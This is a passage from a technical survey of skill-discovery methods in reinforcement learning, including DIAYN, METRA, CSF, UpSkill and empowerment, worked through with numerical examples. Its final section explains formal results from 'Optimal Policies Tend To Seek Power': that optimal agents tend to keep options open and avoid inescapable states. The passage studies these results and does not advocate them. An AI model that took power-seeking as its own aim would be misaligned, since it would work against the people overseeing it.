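Researchers could do something similar with skill discovery. After training an agent with a discriminator that sees its position, they could stop all learning and switch to a discriminator that sees only its posture. The new discriminator could not distinguish skills that differ only in where the agent goes. A DIAYN policy would behave exactly as before because it has no access to the discriminator. An agent that planned by predicting the new discriminator's guesses could change its behaviour at once, which would show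 that the prospect of being recognisable guided its decisions.

Another test is whether an agent will give up other rewards to practise. There is good evidence that animals will, since hungry rats have put up with electric shocks to explore. A fair version of the test is harder to design for a machine. If a researcher simply adds the skill reward to a task reward, the agent will give up some of one to get more of the other, but the researcher has decided how much each is worth. With 50 skills and equal weights, for example, an agent would give up as much as 3.9 points of task reward per step to take its skills from unrecognisable to fully recognisable.

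A more informative test is whether the agent accepts a loss now to become more capable later. Suppose the agent with three skills earns 0.918 bits per trial and could learn to reach state C by practising for ten trials without reward, losing 9.18 bits. Afterwards it would earn 1.585 bits per trial, which is 0.667 more than before, so it would recover the loss after 14 trials. Someone who wanted to become more competent might well accept this. The standard methods can't account for this trade-off, because they maximise reward within each trial and leave out the value of future learning. In practice, agents trained with them tend to give up later capability to avoid a loss now, as Strouse and colleagues found when their basic agent barely left the first room.

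A third test is to change how the world responds and see whether the agent regains control. Colas and colleagues ran such a test on CURIOUS by shifting the agent's perception of a cube, and the agent recovered faster when it chose goals by learning progress. The original experiments on variational intrinsic control and DIAYN did not include such a change.

The result for a mutual-information agent could be quite different. Suppose an agent has two skills, one for going to the left end of a corridor and one for going to the right, and a researcher swaps the effects of its two actions. Each skill now takes the agent to the wrong end, just as reliably. At first the discriminator guesses wrongly and the reward is low. The policy could relearn both routes, but the discriminator could instead learn the new destinations, which would bring the mutual information back to 1 bit without any change in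 the policy. The agent would then receive its full reward but still go right when given the code for "left". To test for a motive to regain control, researchers would therefore have to measure whether each code leads to its old destination again, not only whether the reward recovers.

These tests would not settle Butlin's question about agency. A network trained by imitation to copy everything a DIAYN agent does would get the same results in any test of the finished policy. Butlin would still deny that the copy is an agent, because it never learned from the consequences of its own actions.

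## Whether distinguishable skills amount to mastery

The mutual information between skills and states does not depend on how far apart the states are. Suppose a robot has two equally likely skills. In one training run, it learns to walk to opposite ends of a building. In another, it stays where it is and learns to hold its arm in either of two positions one time step apart. If the discriminator can always recognise the skill, the robot earns the same reward in both cases, log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

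Adding more codes doesn't necessarily lead the robot to learn to walk. If it has ten joints, each with two recognisable positions, it can hold 2¹⁰ = 1,024 poses, so it could have 1,024 fully distinguishable skills without taking a step.

We normally expect someone who has mastered an environment to be able to produce a wide range of results in it, including difficult ones and ones that other people ask for. Researchers usually measure this by how much of the environment an agent's skills cover (state coverage) and how well the agent can use them for downstream tasks.

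### Skills that stay near the start

Coverage can be poor even when the agent has no joints to pose. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained agents that observe their position in two-dimensional mazes and choose how to move. They tested two simplified methods, one that guessed the code from the state, as DIAYN does, and one that predicted the state from the code, as DADS does. In a maze with narrow gaps between rooms, most skills from both methods went to different parts of the first room. A policy with random weights already visited the same area, so training did little more than divide that area among the codes.

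Part of the cause is the low reward for new states, which also held back Gregor and colleagues' agents. Campos and colleagues show mathematically that both forms of mutual information have this problem, even if the learned probabilities perfectly match the agent's experience so far. Predicting states instead of guessing codes therefore doesn't avoid it.

The skills also depended heavily on where the agent started. In a long corridor, agents that started in the middle learned completely different skills from agents that started towards the left, although both could reach the whole corridor. By contrast, someone who knows a building well can use all of it, whichever door they first came in through.

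Campos and colleagues propose splitting skill discovery into three stages:

1. **Explore.** Collect states from all over the environment, either with a separate exploration method or from an oracle, which is a program that supplies valid states directly.
2. **Discover.** Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a code and then reconstructs it. This divides the states among the codes and gives q(s|z), the probability of each state under each code.
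3. **Learn.** Train the policy with the reward log q(s|z), so that each skill goes to the states that belong to its code.

The resulting skills covered the mazes and changed little when the agent started elsewhere. A designer could also limit the first stage to one side of a maze, and the agent would then learn skills only for that side.

The third stage still maximises the mutual information between skills and states, but the first stage determines which states the skills will cover. In the maze with narrow gaps, the exploration method failed and Campos and colleagues had to use the oracle. The agent therefore learned to reach places all over the maze, but it did not find those places through its own exploration.

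The reward in the third stage can also trap the agent. Campos and colleagues gave each code a bell curve around its target, so the reward depends on straight-line distance, regardless of walls. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the agent is pressed against a wall, half a metre from a target on the other side. Its reward is 0.125 nats below the maximum. If the route around the wall passes through a point 4 metres from the target, the reward there is 8 nats below the maximum, so the agent gets more reward in the short run by staying at the wall. They needed an additional technique to get agents out of such traps.

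### A reward for going further

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces mutual information with a measure that depends on the distance between states, defined as the time it takes to travel between them. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual joint distribution of states and codes and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated. METRA instead uses the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

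Suppose two equally likely skills each lead to their own place, and the places are D steps apart. If skills and places were unrelated, each skill would end in each place half the time. Getting to that arrangement without changing the skill codes means moving half of each skill's probability D steps, so the average distance moved is D/2. That average is 0.5 steps for two arm positions one step apart and 50 steps for two rooms 100 steps apart, but the mutual information is 0.69 nats in both cases.

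The distance between two states is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This definition makes sense even when the agent sees only camera images. Two images may differ in most of their pixels because the camera turned slightly, or in very few because a small object moved somewhere hard to reach.

The Wasserstein distance is difficult to calculate directly, so Park and colleagues simplify it until they reach a reward that is easy to compute. A network φ places each state at a point in a space with only a few dimensions, and each skill code z is a direction in that space, represented by an arrow of length 1. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

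r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where the dot product measures how far the step goes in the direction z. Training must also keep φ(s) and φ(s′) no more than 1 apart whenever the agent can get from one state to the other in a single step. Without this limit, the network could increase the reward just by stretching the space.

Over a trial of T steps, the intermediate positions cancel:

(φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) · z + … + (φ(s_T) − φ(s_{T−1})) · z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z

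The total reward is therefore the agent's overall displacement in the skill's direction. The agent can earn up to 100 by reaching a place 100 steps from the start, but at most 1 by reaching a pose one step away, however long it holds that pose. A robot that raises its arm and lowers it again gains up to 1 and then loses it, whereas a DIAYN robot can collect log N at every step for standing still in a recognisable pose.

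The small number of dimensions also matters. Park and colleagues gave the ant only two, so the network couldn't record everything about the ant's state. The reward is highest when the network records whatever takes longest to change. A leg can move through its whole range in a few time steps, while crossing the floor takes many, so the two dimensions come to represent the ant's position on the floor. Park and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, their method is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that summarises data by the directions in which it varies most.

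METRA assumes that the distance between two states is the same in both directions. When it isn't, the shorter distance limits how far apart the states can be in the learned space. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 steps to climb back up, the top and bottom can be at most 1 apart, so the total reward for the climb is at most 1. The reward therefore undervalues any achievement slow to produce but quick to undo, such as stacking blocks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could be too restrictive in some environments, and suggest using a distance that can differ by direction.

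### What METRA's robots could do

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. In two of them, an ant and a half-cheetah received numerical measurements of their state. In the other three, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64-by-64-pixel images. They neither ended trials early nor restricted what the skills could depend on, two aids that earlier work had used.

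Only METRA learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around in varied ways from images alone. DIAYN's skills covered little ground. A method that maximised straight-line distance between states learned to travel from numerical measurements but not from images.

The comparison also included methods that reward novelty rather than distinguishable skills. They failed to cover the floor even with the ant, whose state has 29 variables, and mostly produced chaotic movements. A robot with that many variables can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without moving across the floor. Seeking out every possible state is therefore not a practical route to mastery either.

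Park and colleagues then tested the skills on downstream tasks. A controller that chose among METRA's finished skills did best or nearly best on five tasks. In another test, they gave the robot a goal state g and selected the skill that points towards it:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

METRA did best on all five goal-reaching tasks without further training, ahead of a leading method that trains a policy specifically to reach goals. This is good evidence of competence in the ordinary sense, because the goals did not come from METRA itself.

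Most of the evidence, however, concerns moving from place to place. In the image-based walking environments, the floor was coloured so that the robot could work out its location. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* explains why walking earns little reward when the agent observes only its own body. A walking robot eventually returns to nearly the same pose it started in, so φ(s_T) and φ(s₀) are nearly the same and the total reward for a full cycle is close to zero. Adding the robot's location to its observations lets it earn reward for walking, but location then tends to dominate the learned space and the robot neglects other behaviour.

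Distance is therefore only a rough measure of difficulty. Playing the piano well is hard, but a pianist's hands stay close to where they started, so a METRA agent would probably get more reward for walking away from the piano than for learning to play it.

### How much of METRA is mutual information

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that we can explain most of METRA's success without the Wasserstein distance. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They analyse separately how METRA trains the network φ and how it trains the policy.

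Write v = φ(s′) − φ(s) for the change produced by one step. The mutual information between the code and the step has the lower bound

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[v · z] − E[log E_z′ exp(v · z′)]

where z is the code in use and z′ is a code drawn at random. The first term is high when steps go in the direction of their own code. The second term subtracts a penalty when steps would also match random codes well. Training a network to match things that belong together and separate things that do not is called contrastive learning, and it is common in image recognition.

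METRA's objective for φ has the same first term. In place of the second, it has the limit on how far apart neighbouring states can be. Zheng and colleagues show that the two have similar effects, because for small steps

log E_z′ exp(v · z′) ≈ ‖v‖²/(2d)

where d is the number of dimensions. With two dimensions and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. When they measured the relationship in a trained ant, the slope was 0.231, close to the predicted 0.25.

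METRA is meant to limit the length of every step in its learned representation to 1, but the program uses a single penalty weight for all steps, which controls only the average. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average squared length should settle at exactly 1. In the ant environment it was 0.988, and some individual steps were longer than 1. The rule that a place 100 steps away earns at most 100 therefore holds for METRA's ideal objective, but not strictly for the trained network.

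The policy is where METRA departs from mutual information. Its reward is v · z, which is the first term of the bound without the second. Zheng and colleagues call the omitted part an anti-exploration term. We can see why by calculating both versions of the reward in two dimensions, for steps that go exactly in the skill's direction:

| Length of the step | METRA's reward | Reward with the second term |
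|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.58 |

Doubling a step's length from 2 to 4 adds 2 to METRA's reward but only 0.4 to the full mutual-information reward. A step of length 2 already makes the code fairly easy to guess, so a longer step adds little information. The full reward levels off because of the term that METRA omits.

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method called contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ directly on the contrastive bound and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. Its critic predicts the total future change in φ as a vector, rather than a single number as an ordinary critic does. The dot product of this vector with z gives the expected future reward for the skill z.

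Experiments compared CSF with METRA on METRA's five environments and a sixth with a robot arm and objects, using ten runs for each. The two methods covered about the same amount in four of the six. CSF did much better with the robot arm and worse with the four-legged robot. When the agents had to reach a given goal and stay there, CSF did better with the ant but somewhat worse with the four-legged robot, the humanoid and the kitchen. Both methods were sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill code, and neither gave consistently stable results in a game with five connected rooms whose layout changed between trials.

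The most informative tests used the ant and removed or replaced one part of a method at a time. Replacing METRA's objective for φ with the contrastive bound made no difference to coverage, which supports the claim that METRA's network learns by something close to mutual information. But when Zheng and colleagues put the second term back into CSF's policy reward, so that the agent maximised mutual information throughout, it failed to discover skills.

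Two other findings also suggest that mutual information is not responsible for the good results. The contrastive bound is valid for any function that scores how well a step matches a code, yet three alternatives to the dot product gave very poor coverage. CSF also multiplies the bound's second term by 5 when training φ. A multiplier above 1 loosens the bound, making it a worse estimate of mutual information, but multipliers of 2, 5 and 10 all gave better coverage than 1. If mutual information were responsible, we would expect a tighter bound to help and the choice of scoring function to matter much less.

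Zheng and colleagues accept part of this. They write that maximising mutual information alone "may be insufficient" for learning diverse skills, and describe METRA's policy objective as mutual information plus an exploration bonus. In their analysis, the policy maximises a lower bound on

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′) − φ(S))

which is an information bottleneck. An information bottleneck keeps what is relevant (here, the skill code) while discarding other information about each step.

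The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both methods learn a space in which direction identifies the skill, and both reward the agent for going as far as possible in that direction. Mutual information can explain why direction identifies the skill, but the agent travels because of the reward for distance. The test that restored the omitted term used only the ant, so it is less certain that every robot would fail in the same way.

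### Borrowing a purpose from people and games

Skills that take an agent further may still not be useful, and this becomes more likely as the agent's body becomes more complex. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* tested DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 controllable joint movements and 359 observed variables. Neither learned recognisable human behaviour. With METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random.

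The proposed remedy starts from 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid tries anything, a network learns to assign each recording its own direction in the skill space. Training then alternates between two kinds of trial. In some, the code is the direction of a recorded motion m, and DIAYN's reward becomes

r = C + κ μ(s) · z_m

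where C and κ are constants, μ(s) is the direction the network gives the current state, and z_m is the direction of the motion. The reward is highest when the humanoid's state matches the recording, so a reward for being recognisable has become a reward for imitation. In the other trials, the code is a random direction and the humanoid has to find a behaviour to go with it.

The network that recognises the recorded motions is frozen, unlike DIAYN's discriminator, so a humanoid that is supposed to punch can't increase its reward by turning the skill into something else.

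The humanoid learned the recorded motions and useful variations on them. The recordings contained a single sidestep to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning in different directions, and to punch at various targets instead of one. In a later test, it had to reach a goal while moving in a given style. When instructed to move backwards, it did so even when the goal was in front of it, which meant taking a long detour. With one of the imitation methods compared, the humanoid ran forwards despite the instruction. None of the recordings showed a turn while sidestepping or moving backwards, so imitation alone had not provided the necessary skills. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding distinct behaviour adds to competence, provided that something else first establishes which behaviours are worth varying.

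Recordings are no help if nobody has recorded the right motions. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, instead ask a person to label short clips of the agent's behaviour during training. The person either names the type of behaviour, such as running or kicking a ball, or marks the clip as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent receives

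r = r_exploration + r_diversity + w × r_relevance

where the last part is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the behaviour is of the intended type. The weight w starts at zero and grows as labels come in, so the agent has some behaviour to show before anyone judges it. The method also assigns an equal share of the skill codes to each relevant type. Otherwise the agent could fill its repertoire with variations on whichever type was easiest.

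Earlier work asked people which of two clips they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues prove that as the number of types of behaviour grows, a comparison becomes less likely to provide information about a relevant type, but a label does not. With labels, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and do backflips, and on a standard set of downstream tasks the method was more likely than not to outperform each alternative. However, a program supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people are slow, inconsistent or unsure what to call a movement.

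Competitive games like those Rho and colleagues used require less human effort, because the rules take only a few lines of code and the opponents are earlier versions of the agent. During training, one policy chooses skills to win the game, and afterwards a person can take over by pressing buttons.

Five people, two of whom had co-written the paper, tried three tasks that the robots had never practised: steering an ant through a maze, steering a humanoid through a maze, and pushing a cube with the ant. After at most five minutes of practice, they succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task. The training games had no walls or cubes, and the tests ran in a different physics simulator.

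Some of the robots' abilities came from combining skills. Most of the air-hockey robot's skills only move its arm to one area of the table and keep it there, but the robot can strike the puck by switching quickly between them. The boxing humanoid punches harder if it first uses a skill that makes it lean back. The usual mutual-information reward doesn't measure this kind of ability, because the agent keeps one code for the whole trial. Two sets of skills could therefore be equally easy to distinguish when used separately, even if only one of them combines into anything useful.

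The game also limits what the robot learns. Rho and colleagues point out that boxing is unlikely to teach a humanoid to handle objects with its fingers.

### Different answers from a language model

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied the objective to language models, where it is easier to check whether different behaviours are useful because a computer can mark the answers. Training a model to answer correctly on the first attempt tends to make all its attempts alike. This is wasteful if a person or program can check several answers and keep a correct one. Researchers measure success in that setting by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If every attempt has an independent probability p of being correct,

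pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

but if all the attempts are identical, pass@k is no higher than p.

UpSkill puts a short label containing a skill number from 1 to 5 in front of each problem. Besides a reward for correct answers, the model earns

Σ log [p(y_t | x, z, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where x is the problem, z is the skill number, y_t is the next token (a word or part of a word) and y_<t is the answer so far. The bottom of the fraction is the average probability across the five skills. Suppose one skill begins its answers with a certain word 90% of the time, and the other four use that word 10% of the time. The average is 0.26, so the word earns ln(0.9/0.26) = 1.24 nats. A stock opening phrase can therefore earn a reward without any change in how the model solves the problem.

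The reward can also count the same distinction more than once. Five equally likely codes can convey at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats, but the formula weights the skills equally at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which one is in use. The total can therefore exceed 1.61 nats, much as DIAYN repeatedly rewards an agent for remaining recognisable.

In the first experiment, a small model received three digits and had to choose one as a target, then combine the other two to make it. When trained only for correctness, the model learned a single, nearly fixed way of answering and succeeded 79.3% of the time, whether it had one attempt or five. With the skill reward, it succeeded 89.7% of the time in five attempts but only 39.0% in one. It tended to use different arithmetic operations under different skills, and some of those operations worked for fewer puzzles.

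In these figures, range increased but reliability fell sharply. If every puzzle were equally hard, at least one of five independent attempts, each with a 39% chance, would succeed about 92% of the time. Together, the skills therefore did no better than independent guesses of the same quality, though they did much better than five copies of one answer.

In the second experiment, Shah and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the change in pass@5 from before this training, in percentage points, for two of the models. The last column shows the results when training included a penalty for moving away from the original model.

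| Model | Correctness reward only | Correctness and skill rewards | Skill reward only | Skill reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8 | +7.0 | +5.2 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +2.8 | +3.6 | +0.8 | +2.4 |

Adding the skill reward to the correctness reward raised Qwen's score by 3.2 points, or about 16 of the 500 problems, and Llama's by 0.8 points. Unlike in the digit puzzles, success on the first attempt did not fall. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model can explain a word problem in many ways and still reach the right answer, whereas changing any part of a three-token sum usually changes the result.

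The third model, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters already trained for mathematical reasoning, did worse. Its pass@5 rose by 5.2 points with the correctness reward alone and fell by 9.8 with both rewards. The comparisons also exclude failed training runs and use the best result where several runs succeeded. The gains are small enough for these choices to matter.

Most surprisingly, both larger models improved with the skill reward alone, without being told which answers were correct. They could already solve many of the problems, and becoming more varied helped them use that ability. By contrast, most of the variety available to a robot that starts with random movements is useless.

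Shah and colleagues also prove a link between mutual information and success. The fraction of the possible improvement in pass@k that the model achieves lies between

1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) and 1 − exp(−C₂I)

where I is the mutual information between the skill and the answer, and C₁, C₂ and η are positive numbers. More mutual information therefore raises both the guaranteed improvement and the highest possible one.

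One of the proof's two assumptions is that the skills, averaged together, behave like the original model. Suppose the original model solves a problem half the time, so at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.75. If it splits into one skill that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 10% of the time, the average is still one half, but trying each skill once gives at least one success with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

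The other assumption is that the more a skill's answers differ from the original model's, the more its chance of success differs too, with η measuring how strongly the two are related. But this assumes much of what we want to find out. Two skills that solve a problem the same way but begin with different phrases are easy to distinguish and equally likely to be right, so they violate the assumption and give no extra chance of success. The theorem shows that distinguishable skills are useful when the differences between them affect success, but the reward doesn't ensure that they do.

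Shah and colleagues tried a version of the reward that compares the meanings of answers instead of their individual tokens. This might have addressed the problem, but it brought no significant improvement. They also tested the GSM8K-trained models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The skill reward generally gave no advantage there, and the Llama model trained with it did substantially worse than the original.

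## Whether a skill-discovering agent keeps its options open

The usual skill-discovery reward leads an agent to build a repertoire of skills but gives it no reason to stay where they are useful. An agent that had mastered four swimming strokes, for example, would have no reason to avoid a desert, where it couldn't use any of them. Similarly, the hiker in the example earns the full reward at the bottom of the mountain.

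### A perfect skill at the bottom of a pit

Suppose a DIAYN agent with two skills can move in four directions on a floor with a pit at one edge. Once it is in the pit, no action gets it out. With skill 1 it wanders around the floor, and with skill 2 it steps straight into the pit.

Only skill 2 leads to the pit, so the discriminator identifies it there with certainty, and the reward at every step is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. DIAYN also rewards random actions. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats, which adds 0.14 per step at the weight of 0.1 that Eysenbach and colleagues used. The agent gets this full bonus in the pit because no action can take it anywhere that would make the discriminator less certain. Only skill 1 has to act less randomly, to avoid falling in.

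Empowerment in the pit is zero, because every action has the same result. On an open part of the floor, the four actions lead to four different squares, so one-step empowerment is 2 bits. An agent that sought states with high empowerment would therefore stay out of the pit.

A larger repertoire doesn't remove the problem. With 50 skills and one pit, the agent does best to send only one skill into the pit, because a second skill ending there would reduce the reward for each of the two by 0.69 nats per step. But if the world had 50 pits that looked different, all 50 skills could end in pits and still earn the maximum of 3.9 nats per step.

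A skill-discovering agent has a reason to stay upright if the designer makes falling end the trial, but if the trial continues, the agent gets as much reward for lying on the ground in a recognisable pose as for running. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, warn that skill-discovery agents may learn to trip and roll, or go to pitfalls and other hazardous places. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, give the example of a half-cheetah that learns to roll in every direction.

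The remedies rely on human judgement about what is dangerous. Kim and colleagues adjust the reward with a network trained on instruction videos, and Yang and colleagues use a large pretrained model to score states by how well they fit human intentions. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which concerns learning on real robots, has the user define a set of safe states and constrains every skill accordingly. These methods may keep a robot out of a pit, but they don't make it prefer places where it can do more.

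### Learning without resets

In most skill-discovery experiments, the simulator returns the agent to a starting state after each trial, so a fall during one skill doesn't affect the next.

Without resets, the agent would draw skill 2 within two trials on average, fall into the pit, and still be there when it next drew skill 1. The discriminator could then no longer tell which skill the agent had drawn from its being in the pit. Once the discriminator had learned this, both skills would earn zero reward from then on. But this loss wouldn't teach the agent to avoid the pit, because DIAYN's policy maximises reward within a trial, and the agent would have been rewarded in the trial when it fell in.

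Variational intrinsic control, which does start each trial where the last one finished, would not penalise the skill that led to the pit either.

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2020), in *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning*, call such places sink states. They used standard algorithms to train agents to control a simulated hopper almost perfectly. When training continued without resets, all the agents failed catastrophically.

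Their own method uses the reward from DADS, which depends on how much someone who already knows the current state can learn about the skill from the next state. In the pit, the next state is the pit whichever skill the agent is using, so the reward is log 1 = 0. If the two skills always move the agent to different squares on the floor, it earns 0.69 nats per step there, or 69 nats over 100 steps. An agent that enters the pit on its first step earns 0.69 nats for that step and nothing for the other 99.

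Lu and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with a pitfall that trapped the agent until the world rearranged itself, every 100 steps. The learned skills went around the pitfall, which they attribute to the connection between their objective and empowerment. However, they had started the agent with 100,000 demonstrations from another agent that already knew the task, which they say made most of the skills relevant to the task. Methods that planned with individual actions instead of skills also avoided the pitfall easily. Lu and colleagues also found that high empowerment alone did not reliably keep an agent safe, and that they needed to plan many steps ahead.

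Long trials also help an agent learn distinct skills. When Lu and colleagues trained a simulated ant with a version of DADS and redrew the code every 200 steps, its skills spread out in many directions. When they redrew the code more often, the skills became less diverse.

Xu, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning of Control Primitives*, replace the reset with a game. One policy tries to complete a task. Then a second policy uses one of several "reset skills" to move the robot away, and the first policy tries again from there. The reset skills earn

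DIAYN's reward − λ × (the first policy's total reward on its next attempt)

where λ sets how much they gain from making the task harder. If λ is zero, this is ordinary skill discovery. Agents trained this way learned better without resets, and their skills also sped up learning on later tasks.

Xu and colleagues intend the task to keep exploration close to situations from which the robot can still solve it. But the formula by itself would reward the reset skills for leaving the robot in a pit, since the first policy could earn nothing at the bottom. The game can replace a reset only where the first policy can undo what the reset skills have done.

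### Control now and control after learning

Gregor and colleagues propose using their method to prepare skills for later tasks, and to build an agent whose long-term goal is to reach the state where it has the most skills available, counting only skills it can learn to use. They write that this agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, rather than those where it has the most control at present.

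Suppose an agent can go to a bare room, where it can already bring about 4 results, or to a workshop, where it can bring about only 2 but could learn to bring about 32. Its control is now 2 bits in the room and 1 bit in the workshop. If it chooses by present control, it goes to the room and never gets the practice that would raise its control in the workshop to 5 bits. To choose the workshop, it would have to forecast its own learning, but the running average in variational intrinsic control estimates only what the agent can do with the skills it has.

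Gregor and colleagues' "dangerous" grid world shows how much an agent's skill affects whether it keeps its options open. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour, the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a corner of the world, where it has a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

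An agent that checks its position before each action can always choose a safe one, but an agent that commits to a sequence in advance soon loses track of the colour. Suppose a correct move succeeds 80% of the time. The second agent's first action is safe because it knows where it started. For its next action, its best assumption is that it has moved, which is wrong 20% of the time. Each later action carries the same risk, so the chance of completing six actions safely is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

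Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact empowerment of every cell for fixed sequences of one to six actions. Empowerment in the square was very low and fell as the sequences grew longer, so an agent guided by this measure would stay in the corridor. With reactive skills, longer skills can reach more of the square, so the square ranks above the corridor. The trained agent learned skills that took it to different parts of the square without falling into the trap. Gregor and colleagues conclude that an agent guided by empowerment with reactive skills would prefer the centre of the square, although they trained only the skills and not a policy for choosing where to be.

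They compare the square to a city, where people walk and drive quite safely because they watch the traffic. Someone who planned every step in advance and then followed the plan with their eyes closed would have more options at home than in the city.

Which places keep an agent's options open therefore depends on what it has mastered. A beginner in the square falls into the trap about as easily as the agent with fixed sequences, so the corridor offers it more control for now. Learning to use the square also means spending time stuck in the corner, and a forecast of control after learning would have to account for that time.

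### Adding empowerment to a task

An agent with a task may have to give up some options to complete it. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, propose two ways to balance the two aims. In the first, the agent receives at each step

α R(s,a) + β log [p(a|s′,s) / π(a|s)]

where R is the task reward, α and β are weights, and p(a|s′,s) is the probability of the action for someone who knows the states before and after it. The second term is like the reward in Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm, but with the next state in place of the final observation. Adding it up over time makes the agent prefer states that lead to further states with many possible outcomes.

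In the second method, a separate policy first trains on empowerment alone. Its average score in each state then becomes a bonus for the agent that does the task.

The difference matters at a junction where four actions lead to four different corridors. Suppose the task requires the agent to turn left every time. The first method rewards the agent for using different exits, so it gives no bonus here. An observer who already expects a left turn learns nothing from seeing the result. The second method gives a bonus of about ln 4 = 1.39 nats, weighted by β, because four exits are available, even though the agent always takes the same one.

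With the second method, we can calculate when the agent should enter the pit. Suppose the pit now has a task reward of 1 per step and the floor has none, while the floor has an empowerment bonus of 1.39 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on the floor permanently is worth 13.9β and staying in the pit is worth 10α. If the weights are equal, the agent should stay on the floor. If β is half of α, the floor is worth only 6.9α, so the agent should enter the pit and give up its options.

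Leibfried and colleagues prove that the optimal values under the first formula are unique and give an algorithm that converges to them. It repeatedly updates the value of every state, running the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm within each update. In a grid world with a goal in one corner, empowerment alone gave high values to the open area and low values to corners and dead ends. As they shifted the weight to the task reward, the high values moved to the goal.

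Leibfried and colleagues also tested both methods on simulated robots. The first method sped up early learning on the ant, and the second did so on the hopper and the humanoid. Neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic, which DIAYN also uses. They did not find this surprising, since a task may well offer its highest rewards in states with little empowerment. They suggested changing the weights during training.

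### Counting outcomes and valuing them

Empowerment counts the results an agent can bring about, regardless of how good they are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R that gives each state a value, and average over many such functions:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

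V*(s) is the total discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and acts optimally for that goal. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. The first factor turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose that for each goal, the value of every state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of n states in one step and stay there. The agent picks the state with the highest value among the n, which is n/(n + 1) on average.

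| States within reach | Empowerment (bits) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the pit) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.98 |

Each doubling of the options adds 1 bit of empowerment, but power levels off because a seventeenth choice is rarely much better than the best of sixteen. The pit has a power of 0.50 because even a state chosen at random has some value. These figures depend on the assumed range of goals, and the pit would have the most power if its bottom were the only valuable state.

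Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look, and can fail to reflect how choices combine. Suppose a visitor can spend the morning in a café or a park and the evening at a cinema or a theatre. In one town any combination is possible, while in another the café leads only to the cinema and the park only to the theatre. Both towns offer two places in the morning and two in the evening, so empowerment is 1 bit at either time. But if each place has a random value between 0 and 1, the best available day is worth 1.33 on average in the first town and 1.23 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring whole paths might correct this. Measured that way, the first town's four possible days give 2 bits and the second town's two give 1 bit.

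Their main results concern optimal behaviour. They prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They also prove that agents maximising their average reward tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as the end of a game of Pac-Man. The pit example is consistent with these results because "most" allows exceptions, and skill 2's reward function is an exception because it is highest in the pit once the discriminator has settled.

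An agent that knows its goal may not need many options. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one route keeps three final states available and another keeps only two. The first route leads to more power (0.75 against 0.67), but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because the first would be a detour. A DIAYN agent is in a similar position during a trial because its code is fixed. Extra options would help it only with later codes, which its reward leaves out.

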